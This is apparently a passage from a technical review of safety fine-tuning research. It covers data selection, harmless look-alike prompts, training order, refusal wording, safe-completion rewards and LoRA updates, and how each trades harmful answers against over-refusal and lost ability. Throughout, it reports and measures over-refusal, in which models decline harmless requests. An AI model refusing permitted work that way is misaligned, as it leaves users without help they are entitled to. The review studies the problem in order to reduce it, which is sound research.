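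DataRx ranks examples by how much they would add to what the model already does. The method needs 100 sample refusals and 100 sample harmful answers. At each layer $l$ it averages the model's internal states for each group, which gives a refusal centre $C_r^l$ and a compliance centre $C_c^l$. Any prompt and answer $d$, with internal state $h^l(d)$, then gets a refusal score:

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^l(d), C_r^l\big) - \cos\big(h^l(d), C_c^l\big)\Big].$$

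For each harmful prompt $x$ in the safety set, the model writes its own answer $y_{\text{own}}$. The example's value is $R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{own}})$, where $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the answer in the dataset. The value is high when the dataset's answer is a refusal and the model's isn't. In a simpler experiment that supports the principle, every answer was the same stock refusal, and training on prompts the model had been answering harmfully improved its safety more than training on prompts it already refused.

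Llama's harmful-response rate was 13.7% after training with DataRx examples from BeaverTails. Part of the gain over random selection comes from keeping only refusals of harmful requests. The category-balanced method of Pham and colleagues also keeps only these refusals, but its rate was 27.9%. On the cleaner Aegis set, the rates were much closer, at 7.5% for random selection, 6.0% for balanced refusals and 4.3% for DataRx. Accuracy on the seven tasks generally changed by less than about two points whatever the team added, though training on a task would be expected to protect accuracy on it.

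Rewriting the safety answers in the model's own words cut Llama's harmful-response rate from 59.2% to 21.5% with BeaverTails but raised it from 7.5% to 12.2% with Aegis. A clear refusal evidently matters more than familiar wording when refusals make up only 1% of the data.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also varied the share of safety data during training on GSM8K. Safer models generally refused more of XSTest's harmless questions, but more safety data did not always make a model safer. Models became less safe as the share of BeaverTails data grew. A small amount of Aegis data helped greatly, but adding more sometimes raised the harmful-response rate again. The team suggests that the model may overfit to the few kinds of risk in the chosen examples, but this is a guess, and the pattern comes from a single task.

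### Safety data for different kinds of task

Safety examples can also cover too few kinds of task. *Multitask Mayhem* (Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would write, code, translate or classify harmful material. Llama 3.1 8B complied with none of the harmful writing requests. After training on 1,000 ordinary translation examples, it complied with 98% of requests to translate harmful text and 91% of requests to classify it.

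Adding 200 safety examples, all about writing text, left the translation figure at 98% and cut the classification figure only to 53%. The same proportion of safety data covering all four kinds of task cut them to 35% and 0%. The 63-point difference in translation is far too large to be chance, even with only about 50 test prompts for each kind of request, though the models are old. The wider safety data usually had little effect on how many harmless requests the models answered. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which went from answering about 95% of harmless summary and translation requests to 83%.

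So broad general data does not make up for narrow safety data. A model that learns to refuse only harmful essay requests may still comply with a harmful translation request.

### What developers report

Large developers rarely publish the exact proportion of safety data in their mixtures. The Olmo 3 recipe is an exception, with about one example in two hundred coming from the safety set. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gave no ratios, but reported that the 8-billion-weight model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-weight model to reach similar safety. The larger model was also better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones, and Meta used more borderline examples in harder risk areas. If small models do need more safety data, they also run a greater risk of over-refusal, and the best mixture for a model the size of Manacá may be wrong for one fifty times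 as large.

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Beijing Normal University and Tencent built LIS, a set of 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. They took the safety examples from TRIDENT-Edge, which has 19,000 and no look-alikes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, to pick prompts that covered as many safety-related features as possible for their length. To make the look-alikes, one model rewrote prompts until a second model flagged them as unsafe and a third judged them harmless.

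The table compares LIS with TRIDENT-Edge and with WildJailbreak, which has both kinds of example. The figures are averages over several tests, in percent.

| Safety data | Examples | Llama 3.1: harmful responses | Llama 3.1: over-refusal | Qwen3.5 9B: harmful responses | Qwen3.5 9B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.1 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
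| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 2.8 | 40.4 |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 28.5 |

Using all of TRIDENT-Edge instead of an eighth of it changed the results little, especially on Llama. Replacing half of a 2,400-example sample with look-alikes, as LIS in effect does, nearly halved over-refusal on Llama and more than halved it on Qwen. It also roughly doubled the harmful-response rate, which had been low. Li and colleagues consider this the best overall balance, but a developer who cares much more about harm than about unnecessary refusals might prefer TRIDENT-Edge. As with the 248 trigger-matched examples, the kind of harmless example mattered more than the size of the set.

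### A theory of overlapping data

If look-alikes and general data both help, should safety data resemble the data for other skills? Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove a result about this in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They use a version of the mixed objective that gives the average loss on the task data a weight of 1 and the average loss on the safety data a weight of $\lambda$.

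Let $G_f$ be the capability gap, meaning how much higher the model's loss on the task is than the lowest possible loss. Their theorem puts an upper limit on it:

$$G_f \;\le\; \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both sets}} \hat{D}(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x) \,\|\, \mu_f(x)\big).$$

Here $\hat{D}(x)$ is the frequency of prompt $x$ in the safety data, $\hat\mu(x)$ is the distribution of answers to $x$ in the safety data, and $\mu_f(x)$ is the distribution of answers to $x$ in the task data. Only prompts that can occur in both sets count toward the limit. If these prompts make up a tenth of the safety data, their answers differ by 2 nats on average, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, then the gap is at most 0.1 nats. The limit is zero if the two sets share no prompts or give the same answers to the prompts they share. By this theory, less overlap gives a better trade-off.

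The proof compares the trained model with an imaginary one that gives the task's answers to every task prompt and the safety data's answers to all others. The imaginary model does the task perfectly and does worse on safety only on prompts that appear in both the task and safety data. The trained model has the lowest total loss, so its capability gap can't be larger than the imaginary model's weighted safety penalty on those shared prompts.

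That argument needs strong assumptions. Chen, Shen and colleagues assume that log-probabilities are bounded, that the model can reproduce the answer distributions exactly, and that training finds the best possible weights. They also assume that some setting of the weights produces the imaginary model, which switches perfectly between two sets of answers. These assumptions exclude interference between prompts through shared weights, which is thought to be the main way refusals spread. Harmful requests and algebra problems are different prompts, so the theorem would allow safety training with no loss of algebra. The losses in real experiments have to come from what the assumptions exclude. The result is also only an upper limit, so a large overlap allows a loss but doesn't guarantee one.

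The experiments don't test refusals either, because they used Orca, a set of general instructions, in place of safety data. A Llama 2 model trained to keep its performance on Orca had a smaller capability gap when the new task was code editing, which has little in common with Orca, than when it was Alpaca, which is similar to Orca. The theory is best read as a warning against contradictory answers to the same prompts. It gives no reason to leave out look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones but are meant to get different answers.

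### The order of training

A developer can shuffle all the data together or train on one kind after another. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these options while teaching three chat models to refuse for two reasons. One dataset trained the models to decline questions they couldn't answer reliably. The other, FalseReject, is designed to teach safe behaviour without needless refusals. All runs used full-parameter fine-tuning.

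| Model | Training | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 62.9 | 65.5 | 26.4 |
| | Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 | 66.6 | 15.2 |
| | Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 | 35.3 | 74.8 |
| | Shuffled together | 55.4 | 52.3 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 69.0 | 62.6 | 35.3 |
| | Knowledge, then safety | 70.5 | 70.1 | 18.2 |
| | Safety, then knowledge | 61.5 | 60.2 | 65.8 |
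| | Shuffled together | 64.3 | 61.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 71.2 | 47.6 | 82.8 |
| | Knowledge, then safety | 69.6 | 51.8 | 32.4 |
| | Safety, then knowledge | 60.3 | 45.3 | 84.2 |
| | Shuffled together | 62.5 | 46.3 | 35.8 |

The order of training made a large difference. Ending with the safety set preserved ability and cut over-refusal in every model, while training on it first lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 30 points. Son and colleagues suggest that putting safety training first broadly suppresses answers before the model can learn to refuse more selectively.

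For over-refusal in Llama and Qwen, a simpler explanation is that the set used last had the most influence. The knowledge set alone raised Llama's refusals of harmless prompts to 59.6%, and FalseReject alone lowered them to 12.4%. If so, "safety last" worked because the safety data discouraged needless refusals, and a refusal-only set in the same position could do the opposite. This doesn't explain Llama's GSM8K score, which fell to 42.3 with the knowledge set alone and to 50.3 with FalseReject alone, yet was 66.6 after one followed by the other. It is hard to see why two stages that each lower the score should cancel out, and the result needs repeating. The safety figures are also odd, since the original Llama refused every harmful prompt in XSTest but only 21% of the blunt requests in AdvBench.

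Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, studied what happens when ordinary training follows safety training, as it does whenever a company adapts a finished model. They trained a pretrained Llama 2 7B on nine pairs of tasks, each combining one of three question-answering tasks with one of three safety tasks, and tried each pair in both orders. On average, training on the question-answering task second lowered accuracy on the safety task by 18 points, while training on the safety task second lowered accuracy on the question-answering task by 4 points.

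Forgetting varied widely around these averages. Learning to answer commonsense questions with "yes" or "no" reduced the model's accuracy at labelling statements as toxic or not toxic from 91% to 53%, close to chance. Learning to answer science questions reduced it by only seven points. Training on two of the three safety tasks ended at points where the loss curved sharply, and across the six tasks this sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting.

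These safety tasks were mostly multiple-choice or labelling exercises, and none taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The small loss in ability when safety came second therefore doesn't contradict the much larger losses after training on refusals. The remedy Ung and colleagues used may carry over to refusal training more easily. They added a third training stage with only 5% of the original safety data, little more than a hundred examples for most tasks. The model's safety accuracy returned almost to its earlier level, with a minor loss on the other task, and such a quick recovery suggests spurious forgetting.

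## Answering harmful requests with more than a refusal

Besides adding look-alikes and general data to a safety set, a developer can change the answers to the harmful prompts, so that the model gives a reason, offers something safe or thinks the request through before it declines. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, has a model criticise and revise its own answers against written principles, partly to produce an assistant that explains its objections to a harmful request instead of evading it.

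### Leaving out the apology

Most refusals in safety datasets combine a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a reason. Kim and Kim (2026) tested these two parts separately in *Refuse without Refusal*. They took 256 harmful prompts from the dataset introduced in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, where almost nine in ten answers have both parts. A large Llama model rewrote each answer as the statement alone, the reason alone, or the statement followed by the reason.

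Kim and Kim trained four base models on each version, adding the same 1,024 general examples from Alpaca each time. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory. Another model judged the answers. On harmless prompts, it counted a reply as a refusal if it lectured about risks or offered vague alternatives. This rule matters because a model trained only on reasons could evade a question without apologising. On 550 answers, the judge's labels closely matched those of human annotators.

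The table shows the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model answered and, in brackets, the percentage of harmful prompts it complied with on another test, MaliciousInstruct.

| Training answers to harmful prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48 (2) | 56 (1) | 50 (0) | 31 (0) |
| Statement, then reason | 39 (2) | 49 (0) | 44 (3) | 37 (2) |
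| Reason only | 71 (6) | 75 (6) | 68 (3) | 65 (3) |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66 (2) | 69 (3) | 60 (2) | 60 (5) |
| Reason only, naming the request | 80 (5) | 83 (8) | 72 (5) | 72 (6) |

Adding a reason after the stock statement made over-refusal worse in three of the four models. The improvement came from leaving the statement out. When someone asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on both the statement and the reason apologised and recommended safety guidelines for balloons, while the one trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Reasons worked best when they named the request, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal" rather than "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

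Leaving out the statement reduced safety only slightly. Llama's compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6%, but its compliance on AdvBench stayed at 2%. Across four tests that include jailbreaks, Llama complied with 20% of harmful requests after training on reasons alone, 21% after training on both parts and 25% after training on the statement alone. Mistral complied with 27% after training on the statement alone, compared with 15% and 16% for the other two methods.

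### Why the opening matters

Putting the statement later also reduced over-refusal, though less than removing it did. Llama answered 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts when the statement came first, 58% when it came in the middle of the reason and 60% when it came last. The other three models also answered more of them when the statement came later.

When the refusal statement comes first, nearly every safety answer begins the same way, and the model's first word becomes highly predictable. Kim and Kim measured this with entropy, which is zero when a model gives all the probability to one token. On harmful prompts, Llama's first-token entropy was 0.04 after training with the statement first and 1.11 after training with reasons only. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the figures were 0.25 and 0.84, so much of the effect carried over to them. The two versions differed little on ordinary instructions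 (0.62 and 0.76).

Even a stock opening that isn't a refusal can make models answer fewer prompts. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest prompts, down from 71%, and the other models lost between 11 and 20 points. The general examples had no such greeting, so the models may have learned to treat it as a label for safety examples and to apply it whenever they saw a few alarming words. Replacing the stock refusal with fifteen differently worded ones helped Llama and Mistral by about 15 points and Qwen by six, but didn't help Gemma. This partly supports Palit and colleagues' account, in which varied answers should partly cancel each other's effects on other prompts.

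In another experiment, Kim and Kim tied the refusal statement to a single word. They chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained a separate model for each, adding the statement only to the answers whose prompts contained that word, about 51 per model. The other safety answers gave only reasons. They then tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per word. Llama answered 88% of the "shoot" prompts after training on reasons alone and 72% when "shoot" was the chosen word. For "steal", the figures were 64% and 52%. This is close to a controlled test of refusal triggers, since the prompts were identical and only the placement of the statement changed. However, the effect was not fully confined to the chosen word. Answers to "money" prompts fell from 60% to 42% when the statement was tied to any of the other words, and to 36% when it was tied to "money".

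Length doesn't explain the advantage of reasons. When the reasons were cut to their first sentence, they averaged 98 characters, close to the 89 of the refusal statements, and Llama still answered 74% of the harmless prompts. The advantage also held in models with 70 and 72 billion weights. It appeared without any training too, when Kim and Kim put a few example conversations in the prompt. Llama answered 81% of the harmless prompts after examples with reasons and 52% after examples with both parts. Damage to stored abilities can't explain that difference, because the weights didn't change.

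### The same general ability

None of this changed general ability much. The next table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic, including MMLU and GSM8K.

| Training answers to harmful prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 53.89 | 46.23 | 55.89 | 61.02 |
| Statement, then reason | 54.08 | 47.06 | 56.65 | 59.96 |
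| Reason only | 53.25 | 47.70 | 56.48 | 58.71 |

Llama's three averages were within a point of each other, and no version was best on every model. Scores on individual tests varied more. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 81.9 with statements only and 69.2 with reasons only, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of questions. But Gemma scored higher with reasons only (65.0) than with statements only (58.2), so reasons had no consistent effect on arithmetic.

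When the training data included general examples, the form of the answer affected over-refusal, but general ability was about the same across the three versions. Kim and Kim didn't compare these scores with those of the models before safety training, so all three versions could have lost or gained the same amount. They also didn't train without the general examples, which outnumbered the refusals four to one and may have protected every version equally. Training on answers that give reasons, without general data, would test more directly whether fuller answers can replace ordinary tasks.

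The form of a refusal has affected ability more in reasoning models than in base models. Some of Zhang and colleagues' models lost much more ability when trained on apologies without reasoning than when trained on the checklist. Kim and Kim may have found so little difference because base models have no habit of long reasoning that a short refusal could interrupt.

### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

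OpenAI went further and changed what counts as a good response to a harmful request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) begins with a weakness of training a model either to comply or to refuse. This training teaches the model to judge the user's intent, which a prompt often doesn't reveal. OpenAI's o3 gave a full technical answer to a neutrally worded question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused when the question began "Tell me how to light" the compound, although both versions asked for the same information.

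Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model reads the relevant safety policy and picks one of three responses: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal with a short reason and alternatives. The training example leaves out the policy text, so the new model has to learn to apply the rules from memory. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

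$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ measures how well the answer keeps to the policy and $h$ how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the problem and suggesting something useful. The scores below are invented.

| Answer to a risky question | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
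| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

If the reward were the sum of the two scores, the dangerous instructions would get 1.0, close to the bare refusal's 1.1. Multiplying the scores gives the dangerous instructions zero and also makes the bare refusal a poor choice. One weakness, shown in the last row, is that a small violation can raise the reward if it makes the answer helpful enough, so the safety scores have to fall steeply where the risk is serious.

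OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy required a refusal if a prompt seemed to seek advice on a crime. The new one bases the decision on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, and it allows, for example, a broad overview of how car thieves work. A user who states an intention to do harm still gets a refusal.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They compared the two on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each prompt. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about wrongdoing. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal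 scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so a gain of this size comes partly from adding advice to refusals. The helpfulness gain was small on harmless prompts, where over-refusal would show.

People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions about 2,000 prompts on wrongdoing. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the other version. They also found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the other version's in 30%. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way, and its unsafe answers were less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also a stronger model in many other respects, so the training may not explain all of the difference.

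These tests measure the quality of answers to sensitive prompts. They don't show whether safe completions protect a model's mathematical ability or general knowledge. A large difference in those abilities would be surprising, because both versions had the same broad set of other training data.

OpenAI has continued this approach in its newer models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure on difficult prompts. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful with legitimate ones, with fewer needless refusals and judgmental caveats. Much else changed between these models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

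Safe alternatives can't fully replace refusals. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes computer-use agents trained on records of whole tasks. Some records were safe continuations, in which the agent avoided a risk and finished a harmless task, and 81 others showed it explicitly refusing. An agent trained only on ordinary tasks had a 49.0% success rate on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, and avoided 6.7% of attacks on a safety test. Adding the safe continuations raised these figures to 53.2% and 13.0%. Adding the 81 refusals as well raised the share of avoided attacks to 66.3%, so a small number of refusals produced most of the measured gain in safety. The safety test counts accidental failures as avoided attacks, so it may understate what the agent learned from the safe continuations.

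### Reasoning from written policies

STAR-1 takes the idea of a fuller answer to its limit, with a long chain of thought about safety rules before each response. Wang and colleagues began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They then built the examples in four steps:

1. GPT-4o sorted the instructions into eight categories, such as privacy, self-harm and violence. Each category had a written policy with an objective and rules for responding.
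2. DeepSeek-R1 received each instruction with its policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer.
3. GPT-4o marked the result out of ten for safety, for using only the relevant rules and for sound reasoning. Only the 2,368 examples with full marks on all three survived.
4. The team removed examples from over-represented sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

Training five DeepSeek reasoning models on these examples raised the share of safe responses by 40 points on average and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1 points. Xie and colleagues found a much larger loss of reasoning ability in s1.1-7B.

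The written reasoning helped mainly models that already reasoned. When Wang and colleagues deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's share of safe responses fell from 93.3% to 79.2%. For an ordinary chat model of the same size, the share rose from 93.8% to 97.5%. Fuller answers are therefore not always better, and they seem to help more when their form suits the way the model normally responds.

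Careful reasoning about policy did not prevent over-refusal. A February 2026 comparison in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* found that STAR-1 training raised a DeepSeek model's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 1.6% to 36.4%. A version of the same model trained with a method called SafePath refused 41.2%. If the test used all 250 harmless prompts, these rates correspond to 4, 91 and 103 refusals.

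SafePath and STAR-1 have little in common. SafePath, as Lee and colleagues describe it, trains the model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone. It therefore tests a fixed opening, like Kim and Kim's "Thank you for asking!", and provides little evidence about the value of longer reasoning. STAR-1 does include longer reasoning, in which the model consults a policy, but all of its thousand instructions are harmful. None of its examples show the model consulting the policy and finding that the request is fine.

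Published results for STAR-1 conflict. *STAR-S* (2026) reports that training on it led to little over-refusal but poor safety, the reverse of what the February comparison and Wang and colleagues' own tests suggest. One possible reason is that papers use the name for different data. For its STAR-1 comparison, *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) added the set's harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which doubled it to about 2,000 examples. That mixture therefore includes requests that the model should answer.

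*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) presents SEAR, which uses reinforcement learning to encourage a model to explore risky readings of a prompt in its reasoning and still finish with a safe answer. For an ambiguous prompt, this includes looking for a harmless reading that the model can help with. Training with SEAR gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than other open models of similar size achieved, including one trained with TARS, an earlier reinforcement learning method that teaches reasoning about safety.

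## Refusal-only training with small weight updates

The remedies so far all change the training data. Another option is to train on refusals alone but limit how training can change the weights. If that prevented the damage, developers would have little reason to collect general data, look-alikes or fuller answers. Two studies of LoRA suggest that this approach may work.

### How LoRA limits an update

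Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. The fixed multiplier $\alpha$ is unrelated to the mixing weight in the safety objective. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, LoRA trains 4,096 numbers in $B$ and 4,096 in $A$. The total is 8,192, or about one for every 2,000 original weights. At rank 32, it trains 262,144 numbers, less than 2% of the matrix's 16.8 million.

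In a rank-1 update, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$, so the matrix's output for an input $x$ changes by $\alpha\, b\,(a \cdot x)$. The update can only add $b$ in proportion to $a \cdot x$, which measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input. If that pattern is a sign of harm, the update has very little effect on ordinary prompts, but if every request contains it, the update pushes the model towards refusing them all. A low rank therefore limits the number of independent changes, but not how strong they are or which prompts they affect. In the experiments of Mou and colleagues, LoRA even moved most layers further than full-parameter training did.

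### Refusals alone on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman first measured how many directions full-parameter training on DirectRefusal changes. They used the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values give the strength of a matrix along each of its independent directions, so ten equally strong directions give a stable rank of 10, and one dominant direction gives a value near 1. In most layers of the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model, the update had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal states can control refusal, so many of these changes looked unnecessary.

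Xue and Mirzasoleiman then trained three DeepSeek reasoning models on the same refusals with rank-1 LoRA, applied only to the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. The LoRA models became about as safe as the fully fine-tuned ones on StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, and their accuracy on AIME24, GPQA and two coding tests stayed close to the original models'. The 14-billion-weight model lost a little on coding and the 8-billion-weight model a little on AIME24, while the 7-billion-weight model improved slightly. They present these results as graphs, so the exact sizes of the differences are unclear.

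Part of the loss under full-parameter training comes from refusals. The usual software for the coding tests starts the model's answer with a line announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that line, partly because it forced the fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would often have refused without it.

The comparison may also make LoRA look better than it is, because both methods used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. That is ten times the best rate in Zhang and colleagues' full-parameter experiments, so full-parameter training at a lower rate might have lost less ability.

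Further tests on the 14-billion-weight model looked for the smallest sufficient update:

- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and accuracy on AIME24 and nearly the best on GPQA.
- **Part of the layer.** Adding LoRA to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, made little difference. Within the MLP layers, changing only the "up" projection, one of three matrices in each, worked about as well as changing all three, and better on coding. Changing only the "down" projection worked noticeably worse.
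- **Depth.** Changing only layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 worked almost as well as changing them all. Sixteen early or late layers gave a worse balance.

Mou and colleagues found a different pattern for rank: models trained with very low ranks lost slightly more ability, and very high ranks weakened the safety gain. Because they kept $\alpha$ at 16, raising the rank also reduced the multiplier $\alpha/r$, which may explain the weaker safety gain at high ranks.

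### Why surplus rank could cause forgetting

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their results with a simplified model in which each task is a single matrix that turns inputs into outputs. Training starts from a matrix $\Theta_{\text{old}}$ that does the old task perfectly, and the new task requires $\Theta_{\text{new}}$. The two tasks use perpendicular input directions, but the new task's inputs also contain a little noise in all the other directions. The loss on the new task is

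$$L_{\text{new}}(W) = s^2\,\|P(W-\Theta_{\text{new}})\|_F^2 + \sigma^2\,\|(I-P)W\|_F^2,$$

where $P$ keeps only the input directions that the new task uses, $s$ is the strength of the signal and $\sigma$ that of the noise. The first term falls as the model learns the new task. The second falls as it stops responding to every other direction, including those that the old task needs. Full-parameter training that continues until this loss reaches its minimum therefore erases the old task completely.

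LoRA has too few directions to do that. Suppose the new task needs rank $r_{\text{new}}$ and LoRA has a higher rank $r$. Under a further condition on the signal and noise, training uses $r_{\text{new}}$ directions to learn the new task and the surplus to erase the strongest parts of the old one. The loss on the old task is then at most about

$$L_{\text{old}} \lesssim C\,\frac{r-r_{\text{new}}}{D},$$

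where $C$ is the size of the loss from complete forgetting and $D$ is the stable rank of $\Theta_{\text{old}}$. With a surplus of four, the limit is about 3% of $C$ when $D$ is 118.5 and 26% when $D$ is 15.5, two of the values that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used in simulations. Each direction holds a smaller share of the old ability when that ability is spread over many. LoRA should therefore work best when the new task is simple and the old one complex, which they suppose is true of refusal and reasoning.

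Complete forgetting in this model requires very long training. If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, gradient descent learns the new task a hundred times faster than it erases the old one. By the time the error on the new task has fallen to 1% of its starting size, the old matrix has shrunk by less than 5%. Stopping early could therefore protect the old task without LoRA. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that reasoning kept declining long after the first few refusals had produced most of the safety gain.

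The theory also assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular inputs. That may be reasonable for fraud and algebra, but a harmless request that resembles a harmful one shares much of its wording. The theory can't predict whether LoRA prevents over-refusal, because it leaves out the prompts where over-refusal is most likely.

### Refusals alone on chat models

Mou and colleagues used LoRA to train models on the same 4,000 jailbreak prompts and safe answers that had cut Llama's MMLU score to 9.34 under full-parameter training, without adding any general data. The table shows each model before and after LoRA training. The harmful-response rate is again measured on WildJailbreak.

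| Model | Harmful-response rate | MMLU | MATH-500 | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.05 → 7.80 | 70.43 → 69.47 | 71.2 → 70.2 | 7.65 → 7.64 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.55 → 6.10 | 75.49 → 73.25 | 74.8 → 71.0 | 8.17 → 7.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.30 → 0.45 | 54.48 → 53.49 | 45.8 → 45.6 | 7.43 → 7.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.70 → 7.15 | 56.81 → 53.36 | 10.0 → 12.6 | 6.55 → 6.20 |

The Llama result is the strongest evidence against the need for general data. With LoRA, the model gave almost as few harmful answers as after full-parameter training (0.45% versus 0.05%) but kept nearly all of its MMLU score, so weaker safety training can't explain why LoRA preserved more ability. Mistral lost more. Its MMLU score fell by three and a half points, and its conversation score also fell.

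LoRA with refusals alone left all four models safer than full-parameter training on the mixture of refusals and OpenOrca did. It also gave three of them higher scores on MATH-500, although the mixture gave three of them higher scores on MMLU. These results show that LoRA can replace general data on these tests, but Mou and colleagues did not train LoRA on the mixture, so it is unclear whether general data would improve LoRA further.

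The loss of ability also stayed small when they added refusals in stages, as a developer might after each new round of attacks. They split 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group at a time. Llama's harmful-response rate fell to 10.80%, then 5.75%, and then 1.50%, while its MMLU score ended at 53.70. Full-parameter DPO on the same groups ended with a harmful-response rate of 8.65% and an MMLU score of 44.65.

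### Whether safety updates avoid the model's abilities

Mou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They found the eight input directions to which each original weight matrix responds most strongly, $V_0$, and the eight strongest for the update, $V_\Delta$. They then computed

$$V_\Delta^\top V_0,$$

whose entries are the cosines of the angles between the two sets. An entry of 0 means that two directions are perpendicular, in which case an input along the original direction doesn't activate that part of the update. Even in the matrices with the most overlap, the largest entry was typically below 0.1 with LoRA. With full-parameter training it was generally above 0.4.

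Values below 0.1 are close to what chance would produce. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and the largest among all the pairs compared in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B would be about 0.06. LoRA's safety update may therefore point in directions unrelated to the strongest ones in the original weights. Each matrix has thousands of input directions, and those outside the top eight also contribute to the model's abilities, so a low overlap with the top eight doesn't guarantee that the update leaves every ability intact.

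Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the idea more directly by removing the part of a LoRA update that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. This made the model less safe until they scaled up the rest of the update. The resulting model scored higher than ordinary LoRA on AIME24 and GPQA, slightly higher on one coding test and slightly lower on the other. Overlap may therefore matter, but reducing it further brought only small and inconsistent gains.

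Other measurements suggest that refusals suit LoRA unusually well. When Mou and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama on 4,000 finance or 4,000 coding examples instead, its general performance fell more and the overlap was greater. Compared with full-parameter SFT, safety training with LoRA also changed the model's internal states less on ordinary requests and more on jailbreaks.

### A disagreement about chat models

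Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA stopped working well when they switched from reasoning models to a chat model. Their explanation is that instruction following is a simpler ability than reasoning, so surplus rank harms it more easily. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Mou and colleagues, whose models were all chat models.

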